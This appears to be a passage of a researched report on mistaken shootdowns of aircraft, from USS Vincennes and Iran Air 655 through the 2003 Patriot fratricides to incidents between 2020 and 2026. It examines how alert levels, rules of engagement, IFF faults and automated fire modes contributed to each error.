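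Captain Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, before Aegis was ready to launch. An operator had requested a guidance radar more than 20 times without success because the officer coordinating the ship's air defence had not completed the authorisation. That officer kept pressing "engage" when the system required him to select a weapon. He pressed the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key. Two missiles launched at 06:54:22. The airliner was still climbing inside its assigned corridor when they struck it 21 seconds later, eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet.

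### What the crew of USS Sides concluded

The crew of USS Sides heard Vincennes call the track an F-14. They pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, got no reaction, and saw it climb. Two of them read a Mode III code and judged the aircraft to be a regular Iranian airline flight. They recalled telling the officer in charge of their ship's weapons, but he did not remember hearing it. Another crew member described growing excitement and yelling in the control room about a commercial aircraft.

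The frigate's captain, David Carlson, decided the aircraft was no threat. According to the Fogarty report, he based this on its course, the absence of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and past experience. The report says he then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. According to Cox, Carlson also took the aircraft for an airliner, but he assumed Vincennes had better information and did not pass on his view.

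Both crews worked under the same rules and had heard the same false identification, so neither the rules nor the identification can fully explain the shot. But the comparison with Sides is imperfect because its crew was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was crossing ahead of them instead of flying at them. Failing to recognize an attack would have endangered Rogers's own ship rather than Carlson's.

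### The first official account

Later that day, Vincennes reported that it had fired on an aircraft at 7,800 feet that was descending at 445 knots and sending a military code. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's early public statements with Fogarty's findings. Most of the errors in Crowe's statements match those in the ship's report.

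| | Vincennes's crew | Crowe's first statements | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 445 knots (512 mph) | More than 500 mph | About 383 knots (441 mph) |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 13,500 feet, climbing |
| IFF | Military Mode II | Signals of an F-14 | Mode III only |
| Route | Off the corridor's centreline | Outside the corridor | Inside it, 3.35 miles from the centre |

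Crowe also said that Vincennes had been in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. The figure of 7,800 feet was the aircraft's altitude as it fell into the sea. One crew member clearly remembered the figure from around the time of the engagement, but the tapes show the aircraft at that height 33 seconds after the missiles struck.

### Scenario fulfilment or missing feedback

The tapes differed so much from the witnesses' accounts that Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They explained the discrepancy as "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who expects an event unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Once the coordinator believed an F-14 was attacking, he would have expected it to descend toward the ship. He also thought the officer coordinating air defence was inexperienced and weak, so he took over some of that officer's role, repeating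 his own warnings at every gap in the conversation. The Fogarty report leaves open the more ordinary possibility that he misread his display or called out decreasing ranges that others heard as altitudes.

Rogers offered another explanation, which Cox accepts. Rogers said he asked about Flight 655 by its old number, 4474, which by then belonged to an American jet descending toward its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet but not of Flight 655.

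*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, statistically compared the crew's recollections with the recorded data and found support for Rogers. Dotterway's main conclusion was that the crew failed to tell two aircraft apart because they lacked negative feedback, meaning information that reveals an error and helps the group correct it. Dotterway also concluded that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought.

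Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of track numbers on the data link, but his timeline partly fits Rogers's account. At 06:51 a British warship used the number 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and a minute later someone on Vincennes selected that track for five seconds. The aircraft was flying at 448 knots, very close to the false speed that the crew reported. But the track disappeared from the system about 40 seconds later, by the time the last reports of descent began. The tapes did not record what the captain or his senior advisers called up on their consoles. A mix-up therefore explains the wrong speed fairly well, but it doesn't explain the repeated calls of "descending" as well.

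The evidence for missing feedback holds whichever account is right. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer to a seat beside him, where the officer also had to talk to the task force by radio, and a less experienced officer had taken over the ship's own air-defence post. The trusted officer passed on the report that the aircraft was descending without looking at the console in front of him, which showed it climbing. He later said that he had no reason to doubt the people he worked with. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone, so the problem here was not overtrust in automation, which played a part in the Patriot accidents of 2003.

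### Weighing the explanations

When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers believed it was an F-14 ignoring warnings, and he had permission to shoot it down, but he waited. He fired 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that it was descending. General George Crist, who headed the U.S. command for the region, thought the last such report "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. By the time Rogers fired, the aircraft was also nearing 10 miles, where the ship's defences became less effective and an Iranian Maverick missile could reach the ship. Because the report of descent came as the aircraft neared that range, there is no way to know which led him to fire.

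Crowe also argued that the false F-14 report made little difference. Without it, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained an assumed hostile, and Rogers would have been obliged to treat it the same way. This defends the crew but undermines the rule, because it implies that the label alone could have led them to shoot down an airliner. Crowe probably overstates the point. The task force commander agreed to the shot partly because Vincennes had identified an F-14, and he might have hesitated over an unidentified aircraft from an airport used by both military and civilian planes.

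Better displays would have helped. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on smaller readouts that he normally left to others. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens and making the IFF console follow the selected track, and Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. These changes address the two worst misreadings, but they would not have removed the "assumed enemy" label or ensured that anyone checked the displays.

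Rogers's choices shaped what his crew expected. The aircraft seemed to be part of an Iranian attack because Vincennes was already fighting Iranians, in waters it was under standing orders to avoid. Cox reports that some other naval officers blamed Rogers's aggressiveness for getting him into that position. Fogarty concluded that Rogers acted prudently on the information he had, found no negligence by anyone, and said that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly into a battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody would be disciplined. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his tour. An officer comparing the two cases could reasonably conclude that the Navy punished missed attacks more than false alarms.

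Most of the widened rules explain less about the shootdown than is often supposed. Captains could already fire in self-defence before the Stark attack, and Rogers relied on self-defence even in the surface fight, not on the new authority to protect merchant ships. The order to assume that everything from Iran was an enemy explains more. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas on 3 July, while the F-14s based there had been flying about one patrol a day, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been in February. Crews had a distorted view of this traffic. Of the 150 challenges that American ships had issued in the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but Crist ordered a correction to the instruction about "all" tracks from Iran.

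The surface battle and the standing label together were probably the main causes of the misidentification. The label marked the airliner as a suspect at take-off, and the crew had reason to believe the label because they were in a surface battle.

### What the higher alert changed

The Navy sent an advanced air-defence cruiser into a narrow sea that more than 1,700 commercial flights crossed in a week. The ship's weapons were ready and its captain expected trouble, so a mistake could lead to a missile launch within minutes.

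The evidence needed to act also fell in practice. The rules still required positive identification or hostile intent, but Rogers's crew inferred intent from a steady course toward the ship, a lack of replies and a position slightly off the centre of an air route, all of which were consistent with an ordinary airliner.

Rogers's authority to act alone mattered less. The rules allowed him to declare an aircraft hostile without permission if there was no time to ask, but he asked anyway and got approval within about a minute from a headquarters that knew only what he had told it. Requiring permission would therefore not have prevented the shootdown. A second opinion from the USS Sides might have, but nobody asked for one.

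Aegis would not have fired if the crew had done nothing. Under the crew's ultimatum, however, they would fire if the airliner's pilot did not turn away, and the pilot probably never heard the warning.

The shootdown did not widen the fighting. Cox says Iranian commanders ordered the gunboats to break off and search for survivors, although Iran maintained that the attack was deliberate. The Pentagon published its findings on 19 August, a day before the ceasefire between Iran and Iraq.

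Because a person fired, we cannot know from this case how Aegis would have behaved in automatic mode. It had the correct altitude, speed and IFF code, so it would not have registered a descent. Its decision to fire would have depended on the conditions somebody had entered. Aegis would not have fired on the airliner if those conditions had required a military code or a dive toward the ship. If they had covered any assumed enemy closing within 20 miles, it would have fired more than a minute before Rogers did.

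## Patriot and the shooting of friendly aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a Royal Air Force Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery he mistook for an Iraqi one. Aegis could not fire at the Iranian airliner without human approval, but at least some Patriot batteries in Iraq were in automatic mode. In the F/A-18 case, an order to make the launchers ready seems to have been enough to make them fire.

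### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control vehicle, where two soldiers sit side by side at radar screens. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries and connects them to the rest of the air-defence network. The batteries and the command post work under the operational control of the Air Force.

The computer first classifies each track by comparing its speed, altitude and path with stored criteria for aircraft, tactical ballistic missiles (short-range ones such as the Scud) and anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's emissions. For a ballistic missile, it also estimates the launch point and the point of impact. The battery sends an IFF query as well. Coalition forces in Iraq used two IFF modes, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1.

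The label determines which rules apply. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's mission in this war was to stop ballistic missiles and that it had no assigned role against aircraft. Patriot could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles.

| Computer's label | Patriot's role in 2003 | Who could decide to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | None assigned | Higher command |
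| Tactical ballistic missile | Main mission | The battalion |
| Anti-radiation missile | Self-defence | The battery crew |

The entry for ballistic missiles comes from Riggs (2004), *Blue On Blue*, an investigation by a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot unit. Riggs says the batteries were at "weapons free", meaning that a battalion could launch without higher approval. In doctrine the phrase refers to how sure a crew must be before firing, and approval is a separate matter, so he was probably describing delegated authority to fire at missiles. A friendly aircraft was fairly safe from Patriot unless the computer labelled it a missile, in which case a few soldiers could destroy it without asking anyone outside their unit.

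Hawley writes that Patriot's automatic mode gives a crew few points at which to influence an engagement, although the crew can halt it or abort a missile in flight. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode because the software handled ambiguous tracks poorly. Crews switched to automatic mode in 1991 to engage Iraqi Scuds, and Hawley thinks the Army came out of the Gulf War too confident in that mode.

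Each launcher has its own setting, which must be changed from standby to ready before the launcher can fire. In semi-automatic mode, bringing a launcher to ready only prepares it to fire. In automatic mode, if the computer has already marked a track for engagement, the first launcher to become ready will fire.

### The Tornado, 22–23 March

Two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March GMT). The second aircraft had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile struck it at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry.

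The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, received no answer and fired in self-defence.

The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending toward its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. The war did not loosen the criteria, so the same descent would have met them on a quiet day.

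A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the label, but the Tornado's IFF set had a fault. The board suspected a power failure, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. Ground crew had checked the set before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The battery could not use Mode 1 instead because nobody had loaded the codes. Its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. McCarthy (2013) points out in an MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, that without Mode 1 the crew had to rely on Mode 4 alone to recognise a friendly aircraft.

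The self-defence rule let the crew fire without asking anyone. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. The command found no negligence and blamed the transponder for the misidentification. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted those rules among the causes because they did too little to stop a battery from mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile and shooting it down.

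According to the British board, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but only the longer one might have allowed a call over the borrowed radio link. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had been a real missile heading for the radar beside them.

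The computer classified the track automatically. According to the British summary, the crew then decided to launch, but Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Either way, the crew had little evidence beyond the symbol on the screen and the missing IFF reply. The missing reply was also one of the criteria that determined the symbol, so the crew could easily have counted it twice.

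### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

Two days later, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted his aircraft. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but the radar belonged to a Patriot battery. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

In this case the pilot made the classification error, and the only automatic step seems to have been the warning in his cockpit. Bertuccelli says the Patriot radar had "illuminated" the F-16. A radar illuminates any aircraft it tracks, so the warning did not necessarily mean the battery was about to fire. NBC News does not report the rule under which the pilot fired or how much time he had.

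The soldiers on the ground also misread the attack. Riggs, who witnessed it, recalled in an article in the AI Incident Database that everyone thought Iraqi mortars were shelling them. The pilot's error resembles the one behind inadvertent war, because he thought he was answering an attack that had already begun. If the radar had belonged to a nervous neutral country instead of his own army, his missile might have started a fight.

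### The F/A-18, 2 April

Riggs's unit had been seeing false missiles on its screens since before the invasion. Some were friendly aircraft misidentified as ballistic missiles, but more often nothing was there. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and yelled at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had similar trouble, but the U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, says Patriot units in different parts of the theatre did not share information about such anomalies.

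These false alarms came from the equipment and could not have been caused by the crews' fear, but a high state of readiness may have contributed. Hawley attributes the false track on 2 April to electromagnetic interference with the radar. John Pike of the research group GlobalSecurity thought several radars reporting separate tracks had confused the computers. A force that expects an attack switches on more radars, which could make either problem worse.

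Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Below him, Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division near Karbala, on the route to Baghdad. Before the war, intelligence officers had told Riggs's unit to expect heavy attacks with chemical warheads there.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the sequence of events from Central Command's summary. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion command post, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". But both batteries used the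 same type of radar, running similar software with a known tendency to display false missiles, so the second report deserved much less weight than the operators gave it.

The command post then gave the second battery an order about its launchers, and the launchers fired two missiles. Navy officials told White's father that the pilot had radioed that he saw the launches. He tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds.

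### What the order meant

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Hawley believes they wanted a "second look" before any shot. This meant a person had to decide when to ready the launchers, but with the system in automatic mode, an order to ready them was also an order to fire.

According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher engaged the track.

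Hawley's team read inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system. Other accounts support the sequence he gives. Riggs published nearly the same sequence in 2004, citing unnamed sources. In his version, an officer told the battery to bring its launchers "up to operate", which set off an automated launch. According to Central Command's summary, as quoted by NBC News, the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status and two Patriot interceptor missiles were launched", and soldiers violated the proper procedures for obtaining launch status. The Washington Post reports that the centre ordered the actual launch, but this is a paraphrase of the same summary.

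There is therefore good evidence that a change in launcher status triggered the launch, but the evidence of what the director intended is weaker. Central Command's summary also says that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they meant to shoot. But Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch, a criticism that fits an unintended launch somewhat better than a deliberate one. A Central Command spokeswoman later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

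If Hawley is right about the director's intention, this is an unusually clear case of a readiness change causing a launch at a misclassified target. The false track was already on the screens and nobody had decided to fire, but the order met the last condition for an automatic launch. In semi-automatic mode, somebody would still have had to approve the shot after the same order.

The director might still have approved it a few seconds later, because two batteries were reporting a missile and he had very little time. But another battery's behaviour that night suggests a short delay could have helped. Riggs's sources said that a battery about 100 miles to the south saw White's lead aircraft, which was still flying, change on the screen from an unknown track into a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but it was farther from the supposed threat, so its officers had time to examine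 the flight data, and they held fire.

The battery that shot White down could have called up the same data by pressing a tab on the display, which would have shown whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Whether this would have saved him depends on what the radar was tracking. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007. In 2017, however, he wrote that the track was a phantom, and that the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 when it switched on near the predicted position. A phantom might have shown a missile's speed. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators may never have been able to determine what the radar was tracking.

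The following day, White's battery had lost contact with the command post, and its screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. According to Riggs's sources, the battery had the authority to fire in that situation, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The sources believed the fifteen tracks were friendly aircraft. The danger and the authority were much the same as the night before, and the screen was, if anything, more alarming, but the crew now knew what a false track could lead to.

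### Overtrust, thin training and lost vigilance

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were fratricides. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, considered this unacceptable and asked Hawley's laboratory to explain it.

Part of the explanation is that enemy missiles were rare compared with friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio that the Defense Science Board rounded to 4,000 to 1. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but because Patriot had so few real targets, they made up nearly a fifth of all engagements. Only a small share of false alarms seems to have led to shots. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks, and only two friendly aircraft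 were lost. Crews or procedures must have prevented shots at many of the other tracks, though some tracks may simply have disappeared.

Hawley looked for the causes in decisions the Army had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the fault, and the Army did not build the results into its training. It assumed that operators would catch the errors and never tested whether they could. Its air-defence culture stressed "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The result was overtrust, which Vane called an "absolute trust in automation".

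The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and thought Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation. The Army made this worse by putting inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Even a well-trained crew would have struggled to stay alert. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thinks people are very poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. Hawley doesn't put most of the blame on the crews, who did what the Army had taught them.

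Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about using Patriot in automatic mode, so he had some incentive to see the accidents as proof that he was right. But the British board independently reached a similar view of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. It found that the crew had been trained to trust the system, and that the training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

Overtrust explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well. Commanders had moved the launchers to standby because they no longer trusted the system completely, and according to Hawley, the director had not accepted the machine's recommendation. The director seems to have misunderstood or forgotten how two settings worked together. The Army's 2003 information paper similarly reports that soldiers knew little about how Patriot's initial settings affected the way it fought. Better training might have prevented the director's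 mistake without changing how much he trusted the computer.

The Defense Science Board put more weight on equipment and organisation. It found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An Army briefing also rated electronic identification as having "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The panel found that air-defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". It judged that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

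### Restricting automatic fire

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically authorised the engagement. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to work, so the order effectively took Patriot out of action. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the effect of the restriction was never tested. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to fire Patriot. In The War Zone's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages* (2026), David Shank, a retired colonel who commanded a Patriot battalion, described a similar chain of command, with a human decision-maker directing a lower unit to engage a specific target.

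The Army also changed Patriot's software, communications and training, but during a 2006 test of the new software, Hawley's team still saw frequent fratricides and the conditions that lead to them. He wrote in 2017 that such errors continued to occur in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### The missiles that Patriot stopped

Patriot performed well against the missiles it was deployed to stop. The Defense Science Board confirmed eight of the nine interceptions as successes and judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Army commanders said the first interception, on 20 March, had protected 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters at a staging area in Kuwait. Crews had to assume that any missile might carry a chemical warhead, and a single hit on a crowded camp could have killed far more people than both shootdowns did.

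This record does not show how much automatic mode contributed. The Defense Science Board's summary does not identify which interceptions used it. The panel also noted that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where those missiles were going to land.

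Hawley accepts that the case for automatic fire is stronger when many missiles arrive together. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 involved attacks on that scale. Shank cited reports that Iran had fired more than 1,500 missiles and drones at the United Arab Emirates alone in the first four weeks. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), which campaigns for missile defence, describes one strike on a base in Saudi Arabia that damaged five tanker aircraft and destroyed an American radar aircraft, which it estimates would cost more than $700 million to replace. The group blames poor coordination between missile defence and measures such as protecting parked aircraft. The loss therefore shows how expensive a failure to intercept can be, but not that a delay in getting permission to fire caused it.

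The two shootdowns of 2003 also happened under different rules, and the interceptions justify only the rule for ballistic missiles. That rule, under which White died, protected thousands of soldiers and left little time for checks. The Tornado's crew died under the rule for anti-radiation missiles, but all nine missiles that Patriot intercepted were ballistic. The Army could have narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles to match Iraq's known weapons, as the British board wanted, and still have intercepted all nine.

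## Aircraft shot down by mistake since 2020, and whether high alert was the cause

In five incidents between January 2020 and December 2026, armed forces mistakenly brought down seven aircraft and killed 214 people. All five forces were under attack or expecting one, but that alone does not show that high alert caused the errors. The fullest official findings concern an airliner over Tehran and an American fighter over the Red Sea, and neither case depended on orders that let a crew fire more freely. None of the seven aircraft belonged to an enemy, so these cases provide evidence about whether high alert leads to mistaken shots, but not about whether such shots provoke an adversary.

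### The misaligned launcher in Tehran

On 8 January 2020, a missile unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after take-off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases used by American forces, and it expected retaliation. Janes reported that Iranian air defences were at their highest alert level, which Brigadier General Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards called a "war situation". Commanders had deployed extra launchers around the capital. One of these launchers, a Tor M-1 vehicle with its own radar and missiles, had arrived at about midnight, and its operator fired at the airliner.

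According to Iran's final report, the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 04:54 and left its alignment wrong by 105 degrees. The airliner was flying north-west on a heading of 309°, but World of Aviation reports that the launcher's display showed it heading north-east, on 056°. It therefore seemed to be coming from the direction of Iraq instead of from the airport. The operator tried to consult a coordination centre, got no answer and fired two missiles. Iranian procedure forbade firing without an order when the centre could not be reached.

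On paper, the operator was not allowed to fire if nobody answered him, and the alert had not given him any more authority. If Iran's account is right, he fired without authorization.

Canada's Transportation Safety Board considered that explanation plausible but said Iran had offered no evidence for it (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021, *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*). Iran had not explained how the misalignment arose, how well trained the operator was or why he could not reach his superiors. Iran's investigators maintained that military activities were outside the scope of a civil safety investigation.

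In Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a Canadian government forensic team accepted that an operator could introduce a 105-degree alignment error (chapter *Operator Action #1*). But the team noted that a Tor launcher would probably drive 100 metres under its own power and would not normally need realigning afterwards. The team also doubted Iran's claim that the launcher was on standby until 06:07, five minutes before Flight 752 took off, while the rest of the force was on high alert.

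The standby claim affects what we can infer from the other flights that morning. Four airliners left the same airport on similar paths between 04:54 and Flight 752's departure. If the launcher was active and misaligned throughout, each of them should also have seemed to come from Iraq. The forensic team concluded in *Command and Control Failures* that the operator had very likely consulted his superiors about these earlier flights, and that they had missed several chances to notice his error. If so, the requirement to ask permission may have protected the four airliners, then failed once the operator lost contact. But if Iran is right about standby, Flight 752 may have been the first airliner the crew saw after switching on, in which case the earlier safe departures are not evidence of restraint.

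Hajizadeh blamed the lost contact on jamming or an overloaded communications system. The forensic team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely, because the heightened alert had generated more messages than the radio links or the staff could handle. But overload should also have affected other launchers, and Iran has not said that it did. If the team is right, the alert did not loosen any rule but contributed to the accident by bringing a newly arrived launcher within range of a busy airport and then overloading the channel its operator needed to get permission.

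The military had to approve every departure, and it cleared Flight 752 at 06:10, two minutes before take-off. A civil-military coordination centre also had access to the flight's radar data. But Iran has not shown that anyone passed this information to the launcher's crew or their immediate commanders.

Both governments had some interest in where the blame fell. Iran's report focused on one operator and so spared his superiors, while Canada had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents. But much of Canada's criticism holds even if Iran's account is accurate. Iran's commanders kept the airspace open while expecting an attack, and they required operators to get permission before firing, with no apparent backup for the communications link this depended on.

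### The minutes of confusion aboard USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the first missile destroyed a jet serving as a tanker. Its two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

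The Truman's strike group had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier and carried out its first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen that evening. Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence, but had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the attack.

Air Force Times drew its account of the night from the Navy's 152-page investigation. Gettysburg's IFF equipment and Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had both been failing for weeks. Link 16 went down for about three hours that evening. The Houthis then responded sooner than the Americans expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend against drones and missiles. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was so surprised by the change that he called his superiors about it.

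A helicopter landing on Gettysburg had also forced the crew to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shooting, and the early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar trouble. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over in the control room and did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. When the two jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", the control-room team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to the investigation as quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

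Gettysburg fired both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 Greenwich time. At 23:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had called a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

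The undetected IFF fault made the "unknown" label look like much stronger evidence of a threat than it was. Suppose a working system recognises 95% of friendly aircraft and a hostile missile never gives a valid reply. A missile is then 20 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to produce a track without a reply. If a fault reduces the recognition rate to 50%, the ratio falls to two, but a crew unaware of the fault will still treat a missing reply as though the ratio were 20. The investigation describes an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, so at least some of the crew's mistaken expectations concerned their own equipment and not the enemy. They could have made the same misjudgement on a quiet night, although they would have had much less reason to shoot.

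Hodges decided to fire, and investigators judged that decision wrong given all the information available to him. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), they found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at the second jet. The official summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training and a lack of cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not challenge the error firmly enough.

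These findings suggest that a poor network and an unpractised team contributed more than broad permission to fire. The Navy blacked out many of the report's conclusions, so the evidence on the rules of engagement is incomplete. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. It has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system used on both Gettysburg and USS Vincennes.

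The danger still contributed to the mistake. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes an official who said the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time. The crew was right to think a missile might be coming. The Houthi attack was also why commanders had sent friendly jets on a mission Hodges did not expect. Task & Purpose reports that the investigators thought physical and psychological factors might have impaired the watch team's understanding of events.

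### Flight 8243, Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Three days after the Gettysburg shootdown, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer approached Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. Something damaged it from outside, and it then crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025 President Putin acknowledged that two Russian air-defence missiles had exploded close to the airliner, and said the Russians had been firing at drones.

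This leaves two possibilities. The crew may have mistaken the airliner for a drone, an error that high alert might encourage. Or they may have correctly identified a drone and fired while an airliner was nearby. Closing the airspace sooner would have prevented the second case, but better identification would not have.

There is little official information about the Kuwait incident. U.S. Central Command reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on the morning of 2 March, Kuwait time, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake. In September, Valduga reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) that the Congressional Research Service, which advises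 the U.S. Congress, also attributes the losses to friendly fire.

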